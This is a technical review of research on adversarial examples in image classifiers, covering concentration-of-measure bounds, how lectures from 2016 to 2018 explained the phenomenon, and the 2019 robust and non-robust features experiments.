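Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every model on this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error. Then d(E) can be at most about

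Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution (99% becomes 2.33). The proof replaces the error region with a cap of equal area, and uses the fact that a single coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21, so making ten thousand times fewer errors only doubles the limit. At one in ten million, roughly the lowest rate that the clean test could have detected, the limit is 0.23. If the network's true error rate was near that level, its distance of 0.18 was not far below the limit.

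The researchers then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. So on this task, network design and the amount of data affected robustness almost entirely by changing the error rate.

One of the designs shows how such rare errors come about. This "quadratic network" squares the outputs of its hidden units, and its boundary is an ellipsoid,

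α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data the network learned such a set. With a million training points it still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point has a little of every coordinate, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

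Ordinary training does not penalize this. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with perfect coefficients and trained it further, its average loss fell, but the attack found errors again after 1,000 steps. The experiment also counts against the linearity hypothesis as a general explanation, because the network was vulnerable even though squaring is not nearly linear.

If photographs behaved like the spheres, a model could become much more robust only by becoming more accurate. This is the opposite of the robustness-accuracy tradeoff, in which making a model more robust makes it less accurate.

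### What the inevitability theorems assume

Other researchers extended the argument from spheres to much wider families of distributions. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) restate a general theorem that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody published the year before. If a classifier has error rate r, the share of inputs within a distance ε of an error is at least h(r, ε), the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set of probability r or more.

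This inequality follows almost directly from the definition of h, so it holds for every distribution. How much it implies depends on the size of h. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, h is close to 1 even when ε is small compared with the size of a typical input. If the inputs form well-separated clumps, all the errors can lie in one remote clump, and h may be hardly larger than r. The theorem also applies only to imperfect classifiers, because it counts an altered input as adversarial if the classifier is wrong about the altered input itself, and a perfect classifier is never wrong.

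Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used a different definition, under which any small change that moves an input out of its original class counts. Their theorem therefore covers perfect classifiers as well. It treats images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns the class no more than half of the cube, then the share of the class that it either misclassifies already or can be made to misclassify by a change of L2 norm at most ε is at least

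1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a slip that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects from the proof.)

If ten classes divide the cube evenly between them, U is 10 for each. With ε = 1, at least 93% of every class is then misclassified or within distance 1 of a point given another label, whatever the training method. A perturbation of norm 1 is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values and so lies in a cube whose diagonal is about 55.

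However, the result depends on U. If a class fills only a smaller cube with sides half as long, its density is 2^3072, and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, until ε reaches 26. A perturbation of that size changes pixels by nearly half their range on average. Restricting each pixel to half its range therefore makes the theorem useless for small perturbations, and real classes are far more restricted because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Most experiments use the L∞ norm, but the theorem also guarantees nothing useful for small L∞ budgets unless the class has a very small share of the cube. A better proof could not improve the L∞ bound much, because Shafahi and colleagues constructed sets that nearly attain it.

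Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided assumptions about density by supposing that a generative model produces the images. Such a model draws d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into a picture. The crucial assumption is smoothness: a small change in the random numbers must make only a small change in the picture. If L is the greatest factor by which the generator stretches distances, and no class makes up more than half of the pictures, then the share of pictures whose label some perturbation of norm η or less can change is at least

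1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If pictures are scaled to match the random numbers, a typical picture has a norm of about √d. When L is 1, a perturbation of size 2L is therefore 20% of the picture's norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The theorem holds for every classifier, and the generator can produce the perturbed picture.

Fawzi and colleagues also offered an explanation of transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of pictures and no class is too large, then at least 79% of pictures each have a perturbation of norm 2L that changes both classifiers' answers. This proves that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack on one network will find them, as happens in practice.

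They compared their limits with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. According to the theorem, a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm. For the same quarter, attacks on an ordinary network needed perturbations of only 0.02%, and attacks on an adversarially trained one needed 0.2%. The theorem is consistent with these results but explains little of the vulnerability, since a network could be 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one and still satisfy it.

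### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the geometry to the neighbourhood of a single image. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of n pixel values produces a noisy copy, and nearly all such copies lie about σ√n from the original. If the classifier is linear, its errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary. An error rate of μ on the noisy copies then fixes the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

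distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, and used PGD to find the error nearest the clean image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell near the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated most from that line, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' error rates in noise would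 suggest, and that explaining them doesn't require anything unusual about the decision boundary.

The theorem behind this comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For any model, it guarantees that the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), but it doesn't limit the distance from the clean image. A classifier could in principle err only on inputs more than 5.7 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image and still get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The measurement rules this out for most networks. Ford and colleagues found one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise.

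They also tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none of them had improved accuracy on noisy images. A noise test takes little compute and could have exposed these defences much earlier. However, attributing adversarial examples to errors in noise still leaves unexplained why networks misclassify noisy images that people can recognise.

### Do real images concentrate?

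Gilmer and colleagues found that their limit does not carry over to MNIST. Unlike points on a sphere, digit images vary far more along some directions than others. The researchers marked off the 1% of images at one end of the direction of greatest variation, and the average digit was 6.59 away from this set in L2 distance. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 1.4%, and the estimated distance was 5.0. That network made twice as many mistakes but was nearly four times as robust, so the error rate does not determine robustness on MNIST.

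Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this check into a general method. Estimating h for a real dataset requires finding the set of a given probability with the fewest images near it. Nobody knows the density of natural images, and there are far too many sets to try, so the researchers worked with samples and simple shapes. For L∞ perturbations, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted the test images in that region or within ε of it. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

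On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they found an error region that contained 1.35% of the test images, and 8.28% were in it or within ε of it. The network of Mądry and colleagues had almost the same error rate and failed on 10.70% of the images under attack, so it was already close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the region contained 14.22% of the images and 29.21% were in it or within ε of it, but the corresponding network failed on 52.96%. Nearly half of its failures were therefore not due to concentration. When the CIFAR-10 region contained about 6% of the images, only 18.13% were in it or within ε of it.

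Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, lowered the estimate further by searching for error regions bounded by a single plane. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the estimate fell from the boxes' 18% or so to 6.3%. Because the error rate in that setting has to be at least 5%, concentration accounts for almost none of the vulnerability. They concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' failures on these datasets.

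Later progress has confirmed the claim that there was room to improve. At this budget, the most robust model on RobustBench fails on less than half as many images as the 2017 network did, but still on far more than 6.3%.

These estimates show that a harmless arrangement of errors exists, but not that any training method can produce it. A plane drawn through image space to keep errors away from the data may look nothing like the errors a network makes. Classifiers tend to err on images whose correct label is unclear, so Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, considered only error regions with at least as much label uncertainty as the errors of leading models. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting they tried. Ordinary concentration estimates, which lack this restriction, had allowed up to 90% in a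 comparable setting. Some of the remaining vulnerability may therefore come from ambiguous images.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests the assumption about density directly. Its experiments enclosed each class of images in the tightest box aligned with the class's main directions of variation, and computed the volume of the box as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes take up a vanishing share of the cube, and a smaller one at higher resolution. With λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing until the average squared change per pixel reaches about 0.25. Real attacks needed between 0.0001 and 0.000001. (The box volumes are rough, because the researchers had to create most of the images by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals per class.)

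### Three claims about high dimensions

Students can easily conflate three claims from this literature: that high dimension makes attacks easy, that any imperfect classifier is vulnerable, and that no classifier can be robust.

A large number of pixels is not enough to show that attacks are easy. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that every classifier of the small digits is vulnerable at some L2 distance if and only if every classifier of digits twice as wide is vulnerable at twice that distance. Relative to the norm of the image, the distance is unchanged, as Tanay and Griffin had found for a linear classifier. Ordinarily trained networks did become easier to fool as the digits grew, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts, which points to training as the cause. CIFAR-10 images have about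 as many dimensions as digits of 56 × 56 pixels, yet networks trained on them were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the complexity of the images.

Resolution matters more when the extra pixels carry real detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* compares networks trained on the same food photographs at different sizes. To fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, the attack needed a root-mean-square change in pixel values of about 4.5 levels out of 255 at 64 × 64, but only 1.9 at 400 × 400. The total L2 norm of the perturbation rose, however, from about 2.0 to 5.2, so whether attacks became easier depends on whether one measures the change per pixel or in total. One would expect an effect of this kind from the dot-product argument if the model has suitable weights, but that argument is about the model, whereas concentration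 of measure is about the data.

Any imperfect classifier is provably vulnerable to adversarial examples on the spheres and on other distributions that concentrate. The measurements contradict this for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at least at the usual perturbation sizes, since a classifier could make its few errors far from most images.

The third claim, that no classifier can be robust, is false for the spheres, where the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. It holds for classes spread widely through a cube, and for images from a smooth generator with many random inputs. Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable in general "ill-posed", because every task has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

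The standard objection is that people easily recognise the altered images, so a robust classifier must exist. Fawzi and colleagues reply that their theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision. If people really do resist small perturbations, then no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images. They add that this resistance is open to dispute, and that with d = 100 it doesn't conflict with the theorem anyway. On a uniformly mid-grey picture, 10% of the norm is a change of about 13 levels per pixel, more than the usual budget of 8, and some changes of that size might well fool a person. A norm is also a poor measure of how visible a change is, because it only measures the distance between pictures.

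In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a general form of the same reply. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability packed into a very small volume. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure requires nearly the opposite, that the probability be spread out. Human robustness is therefore evidence that natural images are packed in this way, as the box measurements also suggest.

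The objection is weaker against the theorems about imperfect classifiers. In image recognition, human judgement usually defines the correct label, so people make no errors by definition and those theorems do not apply to them. Human vision is also not evidence that a network can learn to be robust from the usual training images. Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network could represent a perfect solution but did not learn one from a million examples.

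## What lectures and tutorials told students, 2016 to 2018

The best-known teaching materials of 2016 and 2017 attributed adversarial examples to linearity. The geometric theorems had not yet appeared. Goodfellow, first author of the 2014 paper that proposed the linearity hypothesis, was lecturing on the subject at Berkeley and Stanford and had just co-written a standard textbook. In 2018, Mądry and Kolter instead taught robustness as an optimisation problem and said little about causes.

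### From overfitting to excessive linearity

Goodfellow (2016) showed two drawings in succession in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley that October. He titled one "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting" and the other "Adversarial Examples from Excessive Linearity". Both consist of a few crosses and noughts, which stand for points of two classes.

If overfitting causes adversarial examples, the network has so many parameters that it draws a needlessly complicated boundary around its training points, leaving patches of the wrong class where there happened to be no data. Under the linearity explanation, the boundary is too simple. It separates the training points but extends far beyond them, so the network makes confident, wrong predictions in regions where it had no training data.

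The slides do not include his conclusion, but listeners wrote down what he said. Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, repeated the lecture with the same pair of drawings in CS231n, Stanford's course on neural networks for vision. According to Chadha (2020), in *What are adversarial examples?*, Goodfellow told the class that researchers had first suspected overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, the errors would be accidents of one model's training, and another model should make different ones. But different models misclassified the same altered images.

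A set of notes in Chinese on the same lecture, also titled *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, adds that the models often gave the same wrong label. The notes also say that adding the difference between an image and its adversarial version to other clean images nearly always makes them adversarial as well. Goodfellow concluded that the effect was systematic and looked more like underfitting than overfitting. His next slide was headed "Modern deep nets are very piecewise linear".

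This argument is good evidence that adversarial examples are not random accidents, but it does not establish that linearity causes them. Any cause that different networks share, including the images they all learn from, would produce systematic errors. The argument also assumes that overfitted models err at random, but on the boundary tilting account they could share their mistakes. Tanay and Griffin published that account in 2016, but Goodfellow left it out of both sets of slides. Tanay retold it for general readers in 2018.

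He showed how tiny changes add up with three perturbations of a digit, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One changes the true class, one is random and has no effect, and one turns the digit into an image of no class. He called 3.96 small and said researchers typically use 7, the norm when each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels shifts by 0.25 (0.25 × √784 = 7). The Chinese notes quote him in English as saying the changes can be "almost imperceptible but actually move you really far". That is true of large photographs, but a 0.25 shift in a digit is visible.

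The same notes report a 99% success rate for FGSM on ordinary networks and cite it as support for the linearity hypothesis. In the 2014 tests, only the linear softmax classifier had reached that rate. A high success rate shows that the loss keeps rising in one direction, but it doesn't show that linearity is the main reason for the vulnerability.

Goodfellow's lecture slide of failed defences includes "Various non-linear units", which should have helped if the problem were too much linearity. He could have replied that these units were not nonlinear enough. Chadha reports that he repeated a hope expressed in the 2014 paper, that a better optimiser would make deep RBF networks trainable. The slide also lists double backprop, which penalises large gradients with respect to the input. In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that such penalties do help.

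Goodfellow sounded more certain in print. In section 7.13 of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), near the end of the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, he, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville write that *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) "showed that one of the primary causes of these adversarial examples is excessive linearity". In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors had only "argued" that linearity is "the primary cause". The textbook's verb is stronger but its claim is weaker, because "one of" implies that there are other primary causes, though the section doesn't list any.

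The three authors support this by repeating the 2014 dot-product argument, though they concede that the whole network is highly linear only "in some experiments". They then go beyond what the argument supports, claiming that purely linear models such as logistic regression cannot resist adversarial examples "because they are forced to be linear". Tanay and Griffin gave a counterexample the same year, a set of black-and-white images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.

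Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an earlier article for a data-science website, has a similar mismatch between confidence and evidence. He sorted beliefs about adversarial examples into myths and facts. He labelled extreme nonlinearity a "Myth", and under "Fact" he wrote, "Our latest experiments suggest that deep models behave too linearly." A reader who remembered only the labels would have mistaken a tentative finding for a settled one.

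### Why linearity suited a lecture

The proof for the linear explanation takes two lines and uses only the dot product. To teach concentration of measure, a lecturer would first have to explain why nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Teaching boundary tilting requires comparing the classifier with a second one and measuring the angle between their boundaries.

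The linearity argument also leads to an attack that students can program, FGSM. In the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, part of the online notes to their 2018 tutorial, Kolter and Mądry write it as a Python function with four lines of code. Within an hour, a student can derive the attack, run it and see a network's accuracy fall sharply. This probably made the explanation more convincing than it should have been, because the exercise shows only that the attack works, which could be true for other reasons.

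Goodfellow's position must also have helped the explanation spread. He gave the talk at Berkeley, in CS231n, at a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning and at a Stanford seminar in January 2017, and he showed the same two drawings again at a workshop that September (Goodfellow, 2017). A course at Georgia Tech (2019) reused many of his slides. A student who met the explanation in a Berkeley lecture, a Stanford lecture and a textbook might have taken these for three independent sources, but all three went back to one researcher and one paper.

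### What training does not ask for

Goodfellow's lecture also contained a second explanation, though he did not present it as one. Under the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate practically any function. His slide on the theorem shows two functions, one vulnerable to adversarial examples and one not. He wrote that networks can represent either, but "Maximum likelihood doesn't cause them to learn the right function". Maximum likelihood is the usual training goal of making the correct labels as probable as possible. The textbook likewise describes neural networks as able to range from nearly linear to nearly constant around each training point.

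If so, a network with linear parts need not be vulnerable, and something in the training must lead it to learn a vulnerable function when it could have learned a robust one.

At MIT, Mądry made this his main point. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) wrote up his lecture of 14 March 2018 for the course 6.883, Science of Deep Learning, as *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Two of his students revised the text later, and it cites a paper from 2019, so it may differ from what the class heard. They give the two-line proof and add that people "sometimes" think of deep networks as locally linear. They call the idea that linear perturbations cause the errors "one hypothesis", but don't defend it or test it against a rival.

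According to the notes, adversarial examples should not be surprising, because standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs and takes no account of an attacker. Adversarial training instead minimises the average worst-case loss. The notes describe resistance to adversarial perturbations as "completely orthogonal" to the goal of standard training. They also cite work that found only about 50 independent adversarial directions around an input, few enough for random noise to miss them. In the 2018 tutorial, Mądry compared adversarial noise to a "needle in a haystack", since a model's average performance on ordinary images can be excellent even if every one of them has an adversarial example nearby.

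This explains why high standard accuracy does not guarantee robustness, but it is an incomplete account of the cause, because models can be robust in ways they were not trained to be. Szegedy and colleagues did not train their networks to withstand random noise, yet small amounts of it hardly affected them. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine was robust on the black-and-white images without being trained for robustness. Ordinary training allows vulnerability, but that leaves unexplained what about photographs or networks makes vulnerability the usual result.

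### Computing an attack and explaining it

Mądry and Kolter taught their tutorial in December 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Mądry gave the first and last parts. In the first, he asked "Where Do Adversarial Examples Come From?" and kept the question on screen while he built up an answer.

The gradient method that finds good parameters in training can also find a harmful perturbation δ. Mądry listed several kinds of perturbation one might allow: those with a small norm, rotations, shifts, and changes that leave another network's features nearly intact. He called the choice of which to allow "an important question" but set it aside.

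All of this is correct, but it explains how to make an adversarial example, not why adversarial examples exist. Mądry's slides do not compare linearity, overfitting and high-dimensional geometry as causes, or favor any causal explanation. The omission fits the talk's stated purpose, since Mądry and Kolter's abstract had promised an emphasis on verification, meaning proofs that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Causes were not the field's priority either. A lecturer in MIT's 2018 computer security course told students that researchers had shown "Mostly interest in their construction, i.e., attacks".

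An experiment in the online notes illustrates the difference between the two questions. Kolter and Mądry trained a small network on MNIST, with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Its error was 1.1% on clean digits and 70.8% under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.1. They then trained a second network of the same design on adversarial examples. Its error under the same attack was 2.8%, and doubling the number of steps hardly changed that.

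The attack code ran the same gradient search on both networks, but it usually changed the first network's label and seldom changed the second's. A description of that search therefore cannot explain why the first network fails.

The reason must be something that differs between the two networks, so it cannot be the attack. It also cannot be the linear building blocks the textbook mentions, because both networks consist of the same rectifiers and weighted sums, or the number of dimensions, because both take 784 pixels. The function each network learned can differ, for example in how steeply it responds to small changes or which patterns in the digits it relies on.

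Kolter and Mądry plotted the loss around a single test digit, along the gradient and along a random direction. The loss climbed quickly for the ordinary network and was almost flat for the robust one. They offered the plots as "some hint" of what might be happening and wrote that there are probably many answers. The plots agree with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' measurements of steepness, but both leave open why ordinary training produces such a steep function.

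Lecturers continued to mix up the two questions. In *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks*, a talk to young researchers, Shamir (2023), one of the inventors of RSA encryption, complained about the drawing that professors put on the board. It shows a cluster of cats and a cluster of guacamoles with a boundary between them, and the attacker takes the shortest route from a cat across the boundary. Shamir asked why the boundary should be so near, which the drawing assumes and does not explain. He also asked how a cat can be close to a car, a boat and a frog all at once, and why the change that turns it into guacamole has nothing green or mushy about it. He was introducing his own theory and had an interest in finding the usual picture inadequate, but his objections do not depend on that theory.

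### What students heard about accuracy

In 2016 and 2017, Goodfellow presented adversarial training as good for accuracy. He ended the Berkeley lecture by saying that it "provides regularization and semi-supervised learning", and his slides mention no loss of standard accuracy. One slide reports that training on two kinds of adversarial example cut a text classifier's error on a collection of news stories from 7.40% to 6.97%. In his abstract for the Stanford seminar, he also promised better performance on "naturally occurring data". The textbook covers the subject because of this benefit. It leaves security aside as beyond the chapter's scope and recommends adversarial training because it can reduce error on the original test set.

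Kolter and Mądry saw the same benefit, with adversarial training lowering their small network's error on clean digits from 1.06% to 0.85%, but they drew the opposite lesson. They warned that the improvement was "an artifact of the MNIST data set" and that they did not expect it in general. The 2017 results on CIFAR-10 supported this warning, since adversarial training there had lowered standard accuracy by about eight percentage points.

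The MIT notes attribute the loss of accuracy to the network's limited size. A straight line may separate the training points of two classes, but robustness requires the boundary to avoid a box around each point, with sides of 2ε, and only a more complicated boundary can do that. In the notes' experiments, small networks trained against PGD gained robustness but lost accuracy. With enough capacity, Mądry and his students wrote, "a robust and accurate solution can be achieved". That was true on MNIST, but size alone did not prevent the loss on CIFAR-10, where even the wide network lost those eight points.

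By the end of 2018, Mądry's account was more cautious. Near the end of the tutorial, he asked whether adversarial training, as a kind of "ultimate" data augmentation, always improves standard accuracy. He then showed a plot in which the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy stayed below the ordinary network's throughout training. Citing his own group's theorem about an artificial data distribution, he wrote that there "can exist a trade-off between accuracy and robustness". His summary slide used the phrase "Might need to lose" about performance on standard measures. This wording fits the evidence, because the theorem shows that a tradeoff is possible but doesn't establish whether one exists for photographs. The slide's title, "Adversarial Robustness is Not Free", is easier to remember and could leave students with a stronger impression than the evidence supports. The title also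 referred to harder optimisation, larger models and possibly the need for more training data.

Goodfellow's message had changed as well. In his keynote of 2018, Goodfellow still noted that some defences improve accuracy on clean images, but added that the strongest recent ones tend to reduce it. He suggested choosing a model by how often one expects an attack. If a share p of the inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

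(1 − p) × (standard accuracy) + p × (accuracy under attack).

Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet network with one defended by adversarial logit pairing. The defended network was the better choice only if p exceeded about 7.1%, so its gain in accuracy under attack was about 13 times its loss on clean images (0.929/0.071). He warned that the accuracies under attack were upper bounds, and a stronger attack on the defended network would raise the threshold.

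Mądry sketched a reason for the loss of accuracy, which neither the keynote's calculation nor the tutorial's plot explains. In standard training, he wrote, "all correlation is good correlation", because a network gains by using every pattern that helps predict the label, even weakly. Together, many weak patterns can predict the label very accurately, but small perturbations can overturn that prediction. A robust network has to ignore these patterns and rely on fewer, stronger ones, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Mądry presented this as the intuition behind the tradeoff and did not return to his earlier question about where adversarial examples come from.

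## The claim that models use real but fragile patterns, May 2019

In May 2019, Mądry's group at MIT developed his intuition about weak patterns into a theory of where adversarial examples come from, and tested it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) called vulnerability to them "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". A pattern generalises if it also predicts the labels of images the network has never seen. On this account, a perturbation that makes a network label a photograph of a dog "cat" adds a pattern that real photographs of cats contain but people cannot see.

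### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. For convenience, they scale each feature so that its average over all images is 0 and the average of its square is 1.

A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ greater than 0, if

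E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over all labelled images. In words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so it helps to predict the label.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ greater than 0, if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation δ for each image, and the feature still correlates with the correct label.

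A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The average in the second formula is then negative, so the attacker can reverse the correlation.

Suppose a collection has equally many pictures of cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1), and two numbers describe each picture. The number x₁ measures ear shape and equals 10y in 90% of the pictures and −10y in the rest. The number x₂ measures a faint fur texture and equals 0.5y in 95% of the pictures and −0.5y in the rest. The exceptions are independent. Dividing x₁ by 10 and doubling x₂ gives two features that are always +1 or −1. The ear feature has a usefulness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, and the texture feature 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

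An attacker who may change each number by up to 1 can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the texture feature by up to 2. In the worst case, this lowers the average for the ears from 0.8 to 0.7 and the average for the texture from 0.9 to −1.1. The ear feature is therefore robustly useful, and the texture feature is useful but non-robust. A classifier that uses only the texture is right 95% of the time on unaltered pictures but never under attack, while one that uses only the ears is right 90% of the time in both cases.

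Ordinary training favours the texture. A classifier with weights w₁ on the ears and w₂ on the texture has an average loss of −(0.8w₁ + 0.9w₂) under the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, so adding weight to the texture lowers the loss faster than adding it to the ears. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, which for positive weights is −(0.7w₁ − 1.1w₂). Any weight on the texture raises this loss, so training removes that weight.

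Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. If the attacker could change each number by only 0.4, the worst-case average for the texture would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the texture would be robustly useful too. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small, and training for accuracy does not favour ears over an equally predictive texture. They also conclude that an explanation of a network's decisions will leave out some of what the network uses if it shows only patterns people recognise.

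The definitions also admit features that do not fit the theory. One example is a score that adds a measure of ear shape to a meaningless quantity that tiny perturbations can change a great deal. The score correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation, but the fragile part of the score predicts nothing. In the version published at NeurIPS later in 2019, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that their experiments resolve it, because a network that learned only the meaningless part would fail on ordinary images.

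### Removing fragile patterns from the training images

If the theory is right, ordinary training on images without useful non-robust features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The last layer before a network's output contains a list of numbers, written g(x), and the output is a weighted sum of them. The researchers treated these numbers as the network's features.

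The researchers first trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random and altered it in 1,000 gradient steps to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to g(x), the list for x. They gave the altered image the label of x. For example, if x shows a frog and the random image shows a truck, the altered image has nearly the same list of numbers as the frog and is labeled "frog". Anything left of the truck is unrelated to the label, because the starting image was random. This reasoning assumes that the gradient steps do not change any other features, which the researchers could not guarantee.

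Finally, they trained new networks on the altered images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The table shows the results for two L2 budgets. A budget of 0.25 allows a typical change of about one level out of 255 in each pixel value.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
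| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Altered to match the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Altered to match an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset, in the third row, gave a network with some robustness. For the control in the last row, the researchers altered the images by the same procedure but matched them to an ordinary network, and the robustness disappeared. The robustness must therefore come from the features of the adversarially trained network, not from the procedure alone. Starting from random noise instead of a photograph gave much the same result, with 84.10% standard accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at the smaller budget. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

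The new network was still far less robust than the one used as the filter. Part of the gap came from a failure to generalise. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the altered images used for training and 62.49% on new images altered in the same way. It fell further, to 48.27%, on test images that had not been altered this way.

Kolter and Mądry's two MNIST networks differed in their training method, whereas these two were both trained in the ordinary way and only their training images differed. Ordinary training, rectifiers and 3,072 input dimensions therefore do not always produce a network as fragile as the one in the first row. But the filter had to be trained adversarially first. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network had a different design from the filter,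 so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

### Training on mislabelled images

The robust dataset shows that removing something from the images makes a network less fragile, but not that what was removed was useful for classification. To test whether it was, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images in which, as far as possible, only the fragile patterns matched the label.

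The researchers started with an ordinarily trained network and chose a wrong target class for each training image, although when they chose at random, the target was occasionally the correct class. They used 100 steps of PGD to search for a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made the network predict the target class. They added the perturbation to the image and changed the label to the target. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

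The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule. A network trained on the original images got 95.3%. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned those quirks. They would not have helped it classify real photographs, so its accuracy would have been around 10%, the same as guessing.

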